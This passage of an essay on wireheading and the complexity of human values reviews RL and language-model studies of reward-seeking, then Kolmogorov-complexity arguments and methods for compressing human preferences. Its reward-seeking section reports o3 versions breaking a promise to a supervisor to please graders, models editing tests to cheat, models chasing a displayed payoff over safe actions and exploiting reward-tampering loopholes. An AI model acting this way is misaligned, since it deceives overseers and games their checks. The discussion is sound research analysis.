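In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) tested this with PPO agents in a small grid world. An agent had to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. It was rewarded for reaching the goal, and it also had three needs: to see new views, to pick things up and to open doors. Each need started at 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1 and grew over time. The agent gained reward when the sum of the squared needs fell and lost reward when it rose. The sum started at 3 × 0.5², or 0.75, so the needs could add at most 0.75 to an agent's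 total reward in an episode.

Metoyer then added an action that reset all three needs to zero. Agents solved the task in 71 of 80 training runs without this action and in 2 of 80 with it. In a second task, they succeeded in 20 of 20 runs without the action and in 0 of 20 with it.

A perfect reward maximiser would have solved the task. On each of the 200 layouts that Metoyer checked, the best plan was to reset the needs once or twice and then go to the goal, for a total reward of at least 1.46. The trained agents were satisfied most of the time but earned only about 0.7.

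The agents' choices stayed close to random, so they were not obsessed with the reset action either. In the runs where needs grew slowly, they used it on 6 to 10 per cent of steps, less than the 14 per cent expected by chance. Metoyer suggests, but did not test, that near-random behaviour already kept the needs low, so the agents had little to learn from except the rare times they reached the goal. They therefore match neither the reward agent nor the utility agent in the greenhouse, and are better described as learners that failed because an easy source of reward was available.

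A small charge of 0.1 for each reset was enough for all 20 runs to solve the task, while a charge of 0.01 rescued only 3 of 20. Metoyer had predicted that agents would go on resetting at the higher price. This was one of nine hypotheses, out of 23, that the results did not support. Several concern "farming", in which an agent repeatedly drops an object and picks it up again to earn relief:

| Hypothesis | What happened |
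| --- | --- |
| A single formula predicts how often agents farm | It failed whenever anything but the growth of needs varied |
| Agents don't farm if each event pays only once | All 10 runs counted as farming, because of a faulty counting rule |
| Agents farm because they start before they have found the goal | Starting them near the goal made no difference (10 of 20 farmed, against 9 of 20) |
| Bigger bonuses cause more farming, unless the algorithm rescales its learning signal | No agent farmed without rescaling, at any size of bonus |
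| Needs that grow back speed up learning | They did not |
| Rescaling increases overuse of the reset | Every agent passed the threshold for overuse with or without it |
| Agents keep resetting at a price of 0.1 | All 20 runs solved the task |
| Farming also occurs in the second task | It appeared briefly, but no run ended with it |
| At least 20% of the runs that found the goal and later failed had partly learned the task | 9% had |

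The last failure changed Metoyer's explanation of the main result. Most agents had reached the goal by chance and never learned to reach it, so the reset had not made them abandon a skill they already had.

Metoyer makes no claim about rewards that evolution produced, but a later study, *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026), comes somewhat closer to that question. It used an evolution-like search to try out different sets of needs and keep those that helped agents learn. The selected needs also helped on a task that was not used in the search. But when Metoyer trained new agents with a reset action that was not available during the search, their average success rate over training fell from 83 to 14 per cent, which was worse than with no needs.

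Humans evolved without electrodes in their brains, so there is no reason to assume that evolution protected us from them. If people are safer from wireheading than agents that learn only by trying actions, it is probably because people can foresee what an electrode would do to them. Such agents cannot refuse an action before trying it.

### Language models and their graders

The best recent evidence on whether training produces reward-seekers comes from Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI. A model that follows its users' preferences usually behaves like one that follows its grader's. To distinguish them, the researchers changed a model's beliefs about those preferences. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents that described graders as preferring one coding style and users as preferring another, and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed.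 If the copies differed in the direction of the grader's supposed preference, the model was following the grader.

They applied this to four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of reinforcement learning and without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the later versions followed the grader more than the earlier ones did. The balance between users and OpenAI's leaders changed comparatively little, so the models had not just become more responsive to authority in general.

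Another test made the model promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, then gave it a task that it could finish only by using the tool. These are the rates at which it broke its promise:

| Version of o3 | Told that graders reward finishing the task | Told that graders reward honesty |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leaders as having the opposite preference. The late version had broken its promise at a similarly high rate before reading any of the documents, so most of the change came from learning that graders reward honesty.

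The researchers also tested models that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had trained on coding tasks, where the models learned to cheat by editing the tests. The gap in favour of the grader was 33 percentage points in gpt-oss-120b, an open OpenAI model, before this training and 86 points after it. In Kimi K2.5, a Chinese model, the gap rose only from 2 to 15 points.

These results make it hard to argue that reward plays little part in what trained models pursue. They are weaker evidence against Turner's main claim, that agents will not come to value reward primarily and for its own sake. He defines a reward-seeker as an agent that reliably prefers getting reward without doing the task to doing the task without getting reward. In the test with the promise, finishing the task also pleased the grader, so the model never faced that choice. The model might also please graders as a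 means to something else, such as avoiding further changes to itself, and Højmark and colleagues do not try to distinguish this from valuing reward for its own sake. In *Fitness-Seekers*, Redwood Research argues that several motives similar to reward-seeking are at least as plausible.

The study is also limited because its upward trend comes from a single training run of one family of models, mostly on short coding tasks, and the invented documents may have changed more than the beliefs they targeted. But there are signs of something similar in newer systems. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Fable 5 internally distinguishes environments that are easier to cheat in. When researchers suppressed the model's representation of the grader, its behaviour changed and it earned less reward in training.

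*Greed Is Learned* (Che and Wu, 2026) comes closer to the choice that Turner describes. Che and Wu trained language models in an artificial world where a display showed how much the model was earning. The models learned to chase the displayed payoff at the expense of the real task, even in kinds of task they had not trained on. They also abandoned safe actions they otherwise always took when the display rewarded unsafe ones, and returned to the safe actions when the display was hidden. Models that had never seen the display in training stayed honest.

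This result partly supports both sides. A visible sign of reward can become an aim that overrides the task, but this happened only in models whose training had included the display, not from reinforcement learning alone. Another study from 2026, *Alignment Risks from Capability-Seeking RL Training*, put models in four environments with different loopholes, including chances to tamper with reward and to grade themselves. The models often learned to exploit the loopholes, sometimes without getting worse at the task.

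### What carries over to people

In one respect, people resemble the models that could see the display. Turner's argument depends on the agent not thinking about reward while it learns, but people feel pleasure while they learn, and from early childhood they can think about getting more of it. If the comparison holds, we should expect people to seek pleasure, among other things, for its own sake, and some to seek it at the expense of nearly everything else.

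The comparison is loose because the signal that trains a brain may not be the pleasure a person feels, as the dopamine experiments suggest. A person can notice that a meal was delicious, but not how much it strengthened their habit of going to that restaurant. The language model experiments also don't indicate that a high reward feels good to the model, so they are not evidence about pleasure.

Research on learning agents casts doubt on two common inferences. In Che and Wu's experiment, training by reward produced honest models as well as greedy ones, so a hedonist cannot show that everyone is really after reward just by pointing out that reward trains the brain. An opponent of hedonism might conclude from Turner's account that people have escaped reward-seeking, but the late versions of o3 give a reason to doubt this, since they followed the grader more as training went on. To find out what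 a person is after, we still have to separate the pleasure from the thing that usually brings it and see which one they choose.

None of these studies measured how many aims a trained agent has. Turner's account gives some reason to expect several, because different rewards strengthen different habits of thought. A child who gets reward from food, play and company could come to care about each. But a robot trained only to handle rubbish might care only about rubbish.

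## Whether many values need a long description

Even if evolution or learning has given people many separate aims, a full description of them might be short. For example, a short set of rules for multiplying is enough to produce endlessly many separate multiplication facts. The wirehead argument therefore needs separate support for its last step, which infers from the existence of many terminal values that they have no short description.

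### The length of the shortest program

The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that produces it. A string of a million binary digits that alternates between 0 and 1 has very low complexity, because the instruction "print 01 half a million times" produces it. If someone tosses a fair coin a million times and writes 1 for heads and 0 for tails, almost certainly no program much shorter than the resulting string can reproduce it. The first million binary digits of pi look just as disorderly as the coin tosses, but a few lines of code can calculate them.

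A short program can generate the digits of pi, even though they look disordered. Human values might be similar, so their apparent disorder is weak evidence that they need a long description. Finding a short program for an object proves that its Kolmogorov complexity is low, but failing to find one does not prove that it is high, and there is no general method for computing it. Repeated failures to summarise human values can make the claim that they are complex more plausible, but a proof is unlikely.

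The measure ignores how long a program takes to run, and it depends on the programming language. Switching languages adds at most a fixed amount to the length of the shortest program, because a program can include a translator. That amount is trivial for a string of a million random digits but could matter a great deal for values. For example, one line would describe anyone's values in a language with a built-in command for "whatever this person would want on reflection".

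*Complexity of value*, an entry in the online AI alignment reference work Arbital, concerns an AI that can't learn more by looking at people once its makers finish it. Its thesis is that such an AI would do the right things only if its goals contained a large amount of data. The thesis doesn't rule out what Arbital calls a "meta" solution, such as an instruction to find out what people want and then do it, which may be short.

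### Explaining happiness to a machine

Arbital derives the thesis from three claims:

- **Intrinsic complexity:** what we want an AI to achieve involves a large number of independent facts that no simple rule generates.
- **Incompressibility:** attempts to reduce these facts to a simple principle fail, and no simple instruction happens to produce very good outcomes either.
- **Fragility:** small changes to an exact specification would destroy most of the value.

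Intrinsic complexity and incompressibility overlap, because if no simple rule generates the facts, no short program can reproduce them exactly. But a short program might still be good enough. A government that cared only about literacy might also happen to make its citizens healthier and freer. The incompressibility thesis is that nothing so simple would work for an AI. By Arbital's test, the thesis is false if we could reliably identify a short specification that achieved enough of the possible value.

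Arbital illustrates intrinsic complexity with an imagined conversation in which someone tries to explain "worthwhile happiness" to an AI. The AI first suggests filling the universe with tiny learning programs that receive high rewards. After some explanation and several sets of labelled examples, it suggests a human brain with a wire in the pleasure centre. After more explanation, it suggests a person in a holodeck, a room that simulates any surroundings. When told that beliefs should be true and relationships real, the AI asks what makes a relationship a good one to be happy about.

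The AI moves from a reward signal to pleasure and then to simulated experience. Wireheading is one of several wrong answers, and according to Arbital, an AI that has ruled it out still doesn't know what to do about the others. Each correction adds a fact that the AI could not have worked out from the earlier ones.

Arbital calls this "a very bad example" but says it may still give a useful intuition. A handful of corrections does not make a long description, and a single principle might cover them all, as with Nozick's series of machines. The phrase "people who know and love one another in the real world" would have excluded the learning programs, the wire and the holodeck at once. But the AI would then need definitions of "people", "know" and "love", which might be very long. The dialogue is therefore better evidence that familiar words have long definitions than that people have many separate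 values.

### Counting the strings that can shrink

Arbital's main reason for expecting simple principles to fail is a piece of counting. There are 2ⁿ strings of *n* bits. A program that shortens one of them by at least *k* bits can be no more than *n* − *k* bits long. Including the empty program, the number of programs that short is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ = 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ − 1.

Each program produces at most one string, so fewer than 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ⁺¹ of the 2ⁿ *n*-bit strings can shrink by *k* bits or more, which is a fraction below 2¹⁻ᵏ. For example, a three-bit string can shrink by at least two bits only if a program of one bit or none produces it. Only three such programs exist: the empty one, 0 and 1. So at most three of the eight three-bit strings can shrink that much, which is below the limit of one half.

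Fewer than one in 2⁷⁹ strings of 1,000 bytes (8,000 bits) can be compressed to 990 bytes, a saving of 80 bits. That is about one in 600 billion trillion, so Arbital's figure of fewer than one in 1,024 is true but far higher than necessary. Fewer than one in 2⁷⁹¹⁹ can be compressed to 10 bytes. Arbital concludes that if an exact description of human values takes up 1,000 bytes, we should strongly expect every clever attempt to reduce it to a slogan to fail.

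The calculation is correct, but it applies to strings picked at random, and human values are not a random string. Ordinary compression software usually cuts a long English text to less than half its size, which almost never happens with a random string. A table of tides for the next century is long, but a fairly short program can produce it from the motions of the sun and moon. The counting argument works only if values are more like random strings than like tide tables, and it gives no reason to think they are.

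A defender can reply that brains are messy products of evolution, so anyone who claims that a simple rule summarises what people care about has to justify it. That is reasonable, but much of the mess in a brain doesn't belong in a description of the person's values. For example, some people get addicted to gambling very easily, but many of them would leave this out if they described what they valued on reflection. It is unclear how much else they would leave out, and counting strings doesn't help answer that.

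Arbital also cites past failures, including Bentham's reduction of value to pleasure and the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber's attempt to reduce all human value to better compression of what we sense. It concedes that there is no central demonstration that all such proposals must fail. The failures are a good reason to doubt the next one-sentence theory, but they are weak evidence about how long a description of human values must be, because one could be too long for a sentence and still take only a few pages. Arbital says that Frankena's list would not fit into one page of Python code. That could be true even if the list fit into two pages, which few people would call complex.

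### Many goods in a few lines, and one good in many

Many values can have a short description. Suppose a bell-ringer wants, for its own sake, to ring seven bells in every possible order. There are 5,040 orders (7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1), and ringing one does not make up for missing another. She has 5,040 terminal values, but a program of a few lines can list them all. If she can also be described as having only one value, completing the set, then the number of values a person has depends on how we describe them. That is another reason not to infer the length of the description from the number of values.

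A single value can also need a long description. A program that maximises pleasure, for example, needs a rule for deciding which physical processes count as pleasure. The rule has to settle whether a rat that licks its paws feels anything, whether a learning program does, and how a second of ecstasy compares with a day of contentment. Carlsmith, in *An even deeper atheism*, wonders whether people who want to fill the universe with pleasure might split into factions with slightly different ideas of the best pleasure. A simple rule for identifying pleasure may exist, but nobody has found one.

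| | Short description | Long description |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **One good** | Diamond (carbon atoms each bonded to four others) | Pleasure, if no simple rule identifies it |
| **Many goods** | Every order of seven bells | Human values, if complexity of value is true |

A hedonist can therefore accept that human values have high Kolmogorov complexity, since someone who accepts the electrode might value a kind of pleasure that nobody can define. An opponent of hedonism can deny it, because a person might refuse the electrode and still have values that can be described in a few sentences.

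Utility functions cause the same kind of confusion as the brain's common scale. An agent whose utility function gives each outcome a single number may still value many things, and the rule that produces the number may be short or long. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that anyone whose choices between gambles are consistent in certain ways chooses as if they were maximising such a number. The proof works whatever the person cares about. If their values are complicated, the rule is complicated too, but it still produces a single number for each outcome.

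In *The Evolutionary Origin of Values*, Heylighen (2026) doubts that anyone could write down such a rule for ordinary life. Someone buying a household product may consider its price, safety, beauty, reliability and environmental impact, and whether they want to support the seller. Even with a fixed list of 24 criteria, they would have to score every product on each criterion and decide how much each criterion mattered. The criteria might also interact, in which case adding up the scores would give the wrong answer. Heylighen argues that people are unaware of most of their values and so can't state them fully enough to program them into a computer.

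This is a good explanation of why nobody has written the program, but it doesn't show that the program would be long. Fluent speakers of a language often can't state its grammar, but that doesn't show how long the grammar is. Heylighen also argues that interacting variables produce so many possible outcomes that nobody could specify a complete utility function. But a short rule can cover any number of cases, as the rule for addition does. A huge number of outcomes increases the time needed to search for the best one, but it doesn't require a long utility function.

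Arbital also acknowledges that a short description can be impractical. A short program might identify human values by simulating the evolution of a hundred billion intelligent species and picking one similar to us. Running it would take an absurd amount of computing power and would create and discard enormous numbers of minds. Arbital therefore limits the thesis to methods that are feasible and acceptable.

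### Why evolution might produce many drives

Evolution gives a better reason than counting to expect people to have many values. In *Thou Art Godshatter*, Yudkowsky (2007) asks why people don't aim only to leave as many copies of their genes as possible, since natural selection favours that. A creature with only that aim is possible in principle. It would not need a separate appetite for food, because it would know that it had to eat to reproduce. It would also have no interest in sex with contraception, which many people enjoy.

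Yudkowsky answers that animals learned from rewards for millions of years before any of them could reason about distant consequences. An animal can't work out that eating sugary fruit in autumn will help it survive the winter and mate in spring, but it can find the fruit delicious. Natural selection therefore produced rewards for things that tended to lead to reproduction, such as eating, mating, building nests, helping siblings and forming alliances. When our ancestors became able to plan, they planned how to get more of those things, which left humans with what Yudkowsky calls "a thousand shards of desire". Rebuilding the brain around one goal would have been a much larger change.

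Heylighen gives a similar account, using the psychologist Donald Campbell's term "vicarious selectors". A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it, so the taste stands in for natural selection. Because each selector is sometimes wrong, evolution keeps adding others. Pain makes an animal pull away from a thorn, and an animal with a more complex brain can recognise the thorn bush and walk around it. According to Heylighen, people settle conflicts between their selectors through something like an internal discussion, and nothing in the brain combines them into a single utility.

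The last part is hard to reconcile with the brain scans that suggest a common scale, and Heylighen reports no experiment that would settle the question. The case for many drives doesn't depend on that last part, though.

The existence of many drives does not by itself establish that humans have many terminal values. Heylighen's selectors include immune reactions to harmful substances, and nobody values those reactions for their own sake. A hedonist can also accept all of Yudkowsky's history. Perhaps eating, mating and making friends are rewarding because they all produce pleasure. Evolution would then have given us many sources of pleasure but only one aim. Explaining how many rewards lead to many aims requires something like Turner's account, in which reward trains people to care about things other than reward. That account has not yet been tested on people.

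### What fits into a genome

If our values come from evolution, the size of the human genome limits how much of them we can inherit through our DNA. The genome has about 3.1 billion base pairs. Each takes two bits to record because it has four possibilities, so the total is 6.2 billion bits, or 775 megabytes. The information specifying inborn values must be far smaller, since the same DNA also builds the liver and the immune system, and much of it is repetitive.

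This limit rules out an inborn list of values that would fill a library of hard drives, but it doesn't show that values are simple. Even a thousandth of the genome would be 775 times as long as Arbital's imaginary 1,000-byte specification. The limit also applies only to what people inherit, which doesn't include a father's love for his particular daughter or a nun's devotion to the rules of her order.

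If a person's adult values result from an inborn learning system and their experience, then

*K*(adult values) ≤ *K*(learning system) + *K*(experience) + a small constant,

where *K* is Kolmogorov complexity and the constant covers the instructions for combining the two parts. A short reward system could therefore produce very long values, with nearly all the extra length coming from experience. But the formula gives only a maximum. If children with very different lives all come to value friendship, then most of the details of their lives make no difference to that value, and a description of it can leave them out.

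Whether the reward system or the finished values matter more depends on what the description is for. A machine that could observe people's lives might need only a short account of how people come to care about things. Arbital's thesis allows this kind of "meta" solution, but Arbital points out that nobody yet knows a simple rule for inferring people's true values from observations of them.

Arbital contrasts values with factual reasoning. Good reasoning about facts has a simple core, which is to prefer simple hypotheses that fit the evidence. This core helps explain how people could work out general relativity when natural selection had favoured their ancestors for finding fruit and avoiding snakes. If values have no such core, an AI that behaves well on three kinds of moral problem may fail on a fourth. Researchers can test this consequence of the thesis, although an AI could also fail on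 the fourth problem because it lacked motivation or made a factual mistake.

### How much a small error costs

According to the fragility thesis, an approximate description of human values would not be nearly as good as a complete one, which makes the need for a long description much more of a problem. In Arbital's example, an AI with 950 bytes of a 1,000-byte specification might achieve none of the value instead of 95 per cent. Those 950 bytes might cover everything about a good life except that somebody has to be conscious to experience it.

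Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, replies that such examples all remove an ingredient completely, so they are little evidence about smaller errors. A picture of a face with no nose looks badly wrong. A child drawing from memory might leave out the nose, but a program that learns from photographs almost never does. Grace thinks leaving out boredom is a similar mistake, one that a person might make when trying to write down human values from memory. She finds it hard to think of a small error that would be disastrous, and doubts that a slightly different concept of justice would be.

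A simple calculation shows how both sides could be right. Suppose a planner has 10 units of effort to divide between joy and novelty, and the value of the result is the two amounts multiplied together. The best division is 5 and 5, which scores 25. A planner that forgets novelty puts everything into joy and scores 10 × 0, or nothing. A planner that gives joy slightly too much weight, and divides the effort 5.5 to 4.5, scores 24.75. If the value is instead the sum of the square roots of the two amounts, even forgetting novelty is far from a total loss:

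| How joy and novelty combine | Forgets novelty | Gives joy slightly too much weight |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Multiplied | 0% of the best score | 99% |
| Square roots added | 71% | 99.9% |

The fragility of value therefore depends on how goods combine and on the kind of error. Nobody has shown that human values multiply in this way, though some may. For example, many people would say that a universe of perfect friendships between beings that feel nothing is worth nothing.

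A slightly wrong definition can be more dangerous than a slightly wrong weight. Suppose the planner counts a lifelike recording of a friend as a friend. As long as it can't make convincing recordings, it will introduce people to each other and do them a lot of good. Once it can make recordings more easily than arrange friendships, it has no reason to arrange more friendships.

Carlsmith describes the general argument, which alignment researchers call "extremal Goodhart". A slightly wrong utility function may agree well with the right one on familiar options, but a powerful optimiser searches a far larger range, where the two may no longer agree. The option that scores highest on the wrong function may then score no better than a random one on the right function. Carlsmith considers this the closest thing to a formal argument for fragility that he has seen, but says it needs a fuller account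 of when and why the agreement breaks down.

Image programs provide some evidence for both views. When researchers adjust a picture to maximize a recognition network's response for an object, they often get noise and strange patterns that look nothing like the object. But when they ask an image generator for its most typical face, they get an ordinary face. This suggests that an AI with an imperfect idea of what people value could be quite safe if it imitates those values, but not if it searches for whatever scores highest by that idea.

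### Whether other people's values would fail too

If any small difference in values leads to a worthless future, other people's values should worry us too. Carlsmith has friends who would be content with a future of experience machines, or with one perfect experience repeated forever. Yudkowsky gives both as examples of futures that have lost nearly all their value. By that standard, he should regard Carlsmith's friends much as he would the philosopher Nick Bostrom's imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips.

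The students Weijers surveyed were almost evenly divided over whether Boris should live in the machine. If fragility applied to every disagreement of this size, the best future by one group's standards might be nearly worthless by the other's. That seems unlikely, although the students were choosing for one man, not the universe. They might also agree after more thought, but Carlsmith points out that someone would have to show that people's values converge on reflection.

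Grace draws a more hopeful conclusion from human disagreement. If people would still differ after long reflection, human values span a range, and an AI whose values fell within it would be no worse than another person with the same power. Carlsmith also expects that many people with such power would create a far better future than one full of paperclips. But nobody has had the power to rearrange the universe to suit their values, so we can learn little from experience with people about what extreme optimisation would do.

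The fragility of value is also less of a concern for someone who accepts wireheading. A convinced hedonist would think that a universe of blissful brains with no novelty or contact with reality had lost nothing of value. Examples like these can't persuade a hedonist that value is fragile, because they assume that things besides pleasure matter.

### Telling a machine to maximise happiness

In 2002 Bill Hibbard proposed programming future superintelligent machines to maximise human happiness. Heylighen recounts Yudkowsky's objection that such a machine would need some way to measure happiness, and that if it counted smiling faces, its best strategy would be to fill the universe with microscopic smileys. Hibbard and others answered that reducing happiness to smileys is hardly a sign of intelligence.

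Hibbard's answer would be good if the machine's goal were happiness and it had made a mistake about what happiness is, because a more intelligent machine should make fewer such mistakes. But if its goal is to produce whatever its program counts as a smile, it could understand happiness perfectly and still make smileys. Heylighen compares this to teachers who concentrate on raising test scores, even though they know that a score is not an education.

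Better measurement would solve only part of the problem. A machine that identified human happiness exactly, down to the activity in every hotspot, would have no use for smileys, but it might still wire up everyone's brain. The smileys result from the difficulty of specifying happiness, while the wired brains result from leaving out every other good. A hedonist, who recognizes no other goods, could welcome the wired brains but would still have to worry about the smileys.

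One commenter on Arbital's entry doubted that the complexity of value makes much difference to what AI developers should do. The commenter argued that even if everyone were certain they wanted only as much diamond as possible, they would not be ready to commit irrevocably to a particular specification of diamond any time soon. They would want a machine they could correct, however long the full description was.

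The reply on the same page was that the difficulty also affects much smaller requests. Someone who asks an AI to paint all the cars pink doesn't want it to fill the galaxy with pink cars. If there were a simple and reliable way to tell good outcomes from catastrophic ones, a limited AI that carried out such requests could avoid many of these dangers without a theory of the ideal future. This is a good reply if the machine searches for extreme ways to satisfy each request, but it matters less if the machine carries out requests roughly as a person would.

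### Values learned from text

Arbital compares writing a rule for worthwhile happiness to writing one that recognises cats in pictures, which it says can't be done by hand. But programs now recognise cats by learning from examples, and language models have learned a lot about human values from text. In *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, Matthew Barnett discusses whether some researchers should therefore think alignment is easier than they did. He focuses on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky founded. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, seemed to follow people's directions and stay within moral limits fairly well. Barnett claims that getting a usable specification of human values out of a machine has turned out to be easier than MIRI expected. He stresses that he is not accusing MIRI of having predicted that AIs would fail to understand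 those values.

Success of this kind shows that nobody has to write the description of human values by hand. That is evidence about how hard values are to specify, but it is little evidence about their Kolmogorov complexity. A language model with 100 billion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 200 gigabytes, more than 250 times the limit for the genome. A program of this size could judge outcomes roughly as people do even if values need gigabytes to describe. A very small model that could do the same would be much better evidence against complexity of value, because its size would put a low upper limit on the length of the description.

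It also matters which values a model has learned. A model may answer everyday moral questions as well as an average person, but MIRI's researchers are more concerned with what people would want after much more knowledge and thought, and nobody has a list of correct answers to that question. For example, a model can learn from text that most people refuse the experience machine and that many of them change their minds when the question changes, but it can't look up which answer they would keep after reflection.

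Even a model that knows exactly what people value might not act on it. In *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, Carlsmith accepts this but thinks that early knowledge of human concepts makes good motives more likely. Natural selection could not have made our ancestors pursue genetic fitness as a goal, because they had no concept of it. A language model learns what honesty and helpfulness mean before its developers start to shape its behaviour, so they can train it towards those concepts. This is plausible, but the training can still fail. The late version of o3 presumably knew what a promise was, and still usually broke one when it believed that graders would reward finishing the task.

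Good behaviour in a test is also ambiguous. Arbital warns that an AI that gives correct moral answers far outside its training may have learned to say whatever makes its programmers trust it. That explanation is less likely if the AI behaves just as well when it has no reason to think anyone is watching. Carlsmith complains that some pessimists treat every case of bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard, but don't treat good behaviour in new situations as evidence that it is easy.

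Heylighen is more optimistic about motives. He thinks language models absorb human values along with human knowledge but have no drive to survive or dominate, because they don't have to maintain themselves as living things do. For him, the remaining task is to make sure they apply what they have learned. His argument is a reason not to expect animal instincts in a machine, but reward in training can produce other aims. Che and Wu's models, for example, learned to pursue a displayed payoff even though they had not evolved to compete for food.

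Carlsmith's main reply to the fragility argument is that developers can avoid depending on an exact description of human values. He is willing to grant that extreme pursuit of slightly wrong long-term goals would leave a nearly worthless world. But he argues that an AI that follows instructions and refuses to seize power only has to reject dangerous actions in the situations it actually meets, which it can do without knowing what the best possible future looks like. Similarly, an image classifier can be useful if it recognises most cats, even if it would miss some conceivable pictures of them. He still thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on such refusals from machines that are smarter than people and have strange motives.

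If that approach works, developers could make useful machines without knowing whether human values can be described briefly. An AI that decided for itself what was best for people would still need to judge correctly whether wireheading is good for them. It could learn little about this from records of everyday behaviour, because in ordinary life pleasure usually comes with the things that cause it.

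## Attempts to compress measured human preferences

Psychologists and AI developers have collected large records of what people say they value and which of two options they choose. A short summary that reproduced those records would be some evidence against the complexity of value. Researchers have produced several short summaries, and most reproduce ordinary choices fairly well.

### Schwartz's circle of values

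The psychologist Shalom Schwartz asked people in many countries how important various values were as guiding principles in their lives. He grouped the answers into ten basic values: power, achievement, hedonism, stimulation, self-direction, universalism, benevolence, tradition, conformity and security. A later version of the list has nineteen. "Hedonism" here means how much a person cares about pleasure and enjoyment, not a theory of what matters.

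Schwartz arranged the ten values in a circle. People who rate one value highly tend to rate its neighbours highly too, and values on opposite sides tend to conflict. One axis of the circle contrasts openness to change with conservation, and the other contrasts advancing oneself with caring about others. Pleasure lies between stimulation and achievement.

Ten values form 45 pairs, and the circle summarises the relationships between them with ten positions. The circle may also help predict how a person's values change. According to *Do Values Change After Major Life Events?* (2026), when one value becomes more important to someone, compatible values tend to rise with it and conflicting ones may fall.

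The circle leaves out the content of the values. Two people who both rate tradition highly may keep different traditions. Nor do two axes show that people have only two values, just as latitude and longitude locate every town in France without describing any of them. The circle also depends on differences between people. If everyone cared equally about not being in agony, their ratings would not vary and no axis would represent that concern, however much it mattered to them.

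Pleasure is only one of the ten values on this map, but that doesn't show that people have many terminal values. Someone who rates benevolence highly might value it for the pleasure of helping, and the ratings can't rule that out. Different psychologists also list different numbers of values. *An Empirical Comparison of Human Value Models* (2018) notes that the developers of newer lists had explained the theoretical advantages of their lists but had not tested whether the lists predicted behaviour better than older ones.

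The ratings predict behaviour only modestly, so a person's choices can't be reconstructed from their position on the circle. In *Values and Behavior*, Bardi and Schwartz (2003) found that stimulation and tradition were strongly related to the behaviours that express them, while the relation was moderate for hedonism, power, universalism and self-direction, and only marginal for security, conformity, achievement and benevolence. One possible reason is that almost everyone helps their friends, whether from kindness or because others expect it, so helping doesn't distinguish people who value benevolence from people who don't. In *Are value–behavior relations stronger than previously thought?*, Lee, Bardi and colleagues propose that the relation is stronger among people who care more about the value.

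### One score for every answer

AI developers have far more data on choices than psychologists do, though on a narrower subject. They show people two answers to the same question and ask which is better. They then train a reward model, a program that scores each answer, to predict people's choices.

Most reward models use a formula that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. If two answers have scores *r*₁ and *r*₂, the probability that a person prefers the first is

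*P* = exp(*r*₁) / (exp(*r*₁) + exp(*r*₂)).

Suppose someone asks how to get wine out of a carpet. Answer A scores 1.5, answer B scores 0.5 and answer C scores −0.5. The formula gives A a 73 per cent chance of beating B, and B the same chance of beating C. It gives A an 88 per cent chance of beating C, even if nobody has compared them. Only the gaps between scores matter, so adding 10 to every score leaves these probabilities unchanged. During training, the developers adjust the model to raise the probability it gives to the choices people made.

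A single score can't represent disagreement about what makes an answer good. If half the users want a joke and half want plain instructions, the best the model can do is score the two answers equally and predict that every user is equally likely to prefer either one. *Open Rubric System* (2026) criticizes such scores for reducing complex preferences to one number, and reports that judgments based on written criteria matched human preferences better on standard tests.

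A reward model summarizes people's preferences in a program that gives each answer a score. The score is one number, but the program may have billions of parameters, so the summary of people's preferences is very long.

### A few statistical components

In *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) looked for a simpler structure inside reward models. They used a reward model built on Gemma-2B, a small language model from Google, to turn each answer in 550,000 pairs into a list of 2,048 numbers. For each pair, they subtracted the rejected answer's list from the preferred answer's. They then applied principal component analysis, which finds the direction in which these differences vary most, then the next, and so on.

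The first component alone was 73.5 per cent accurate at picking the better answer on RewardBench, a standard test. A single score trained on the same pairs was 73.3 per cent accurate. Weighting the first 100 components using 15 examples from each category of question raised accuracy to 81.4 per cent. Using more than 100 of the 2,048 components improved accuracy little further.

The components contributed less to this result than the apparent compression suggests. A hundred directions chosen at random, with weights fitted in the same way, reached 78.7 per cent, so about two-thirds of the improvement over the single score came from adjusting the weights to each kind of question. The method also relies on a model that had already learned from human preferences. Reversing all 550,000 choices would leave the components the same, because the analysis depends only on where the differences are large,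 not on which end of a direction people prefer. GPT models also made some of the choices.

The components suggest that a single score misses part of what people prefer. The trained score picked the more user-friendly answer 51 per cent of the time, barely better than chance, while one of the first 100 components picked it 80 per cent of the time. *LoRe* (2025) represents differences between people in a similar way, describing each user by a few weights on a shared set of reward functions.

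Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, used dimensions with names. They asked a language model for reasons to choose each option in many pairs, then condensed the reasons into ten dimensions. For moral dilemmas these included privacy, efficiency and adherence to tradition, and for films, humour and emotional depth. About 450 people made 20 choices between responses to moral dilemmas, and another 449 chose between films. The researchers fitted each person's weights on the ten dimensions and used them to predict choices left out of the fitting. The predictions were more accurate than with ten random dimensions, by 8.1 percentage points for dilemmas and 6.8 points for films.

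The ten named dimensions covered about 15 per cent of the variation between options in the language model's representation. Ten statistical components covered more but predicted people's choices no better. People seem to ignore most of the ways two films differ, which is good evidence that their ordinary choices are simpler than the options. For AI answers, fifteen named dimensions covered 6 per cent of the variation.

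Some participants could also delete the program's wrong guesses about their tastes. For films, this did not make the profile better at predicting their choices, but they still preferred the edited version.

### A few written principles

A list of principles in plain English is easier to check than 100 directions in a space of 2,048 dimensions. In *Inverse Constitutional AI*, Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024) had a language model look at pairs of answers and suggest principles that might explain each choice, such as "select the more polite output". They merged similar principles and kept the five that best matched the choices. A language model then used these five to choose between new answers.

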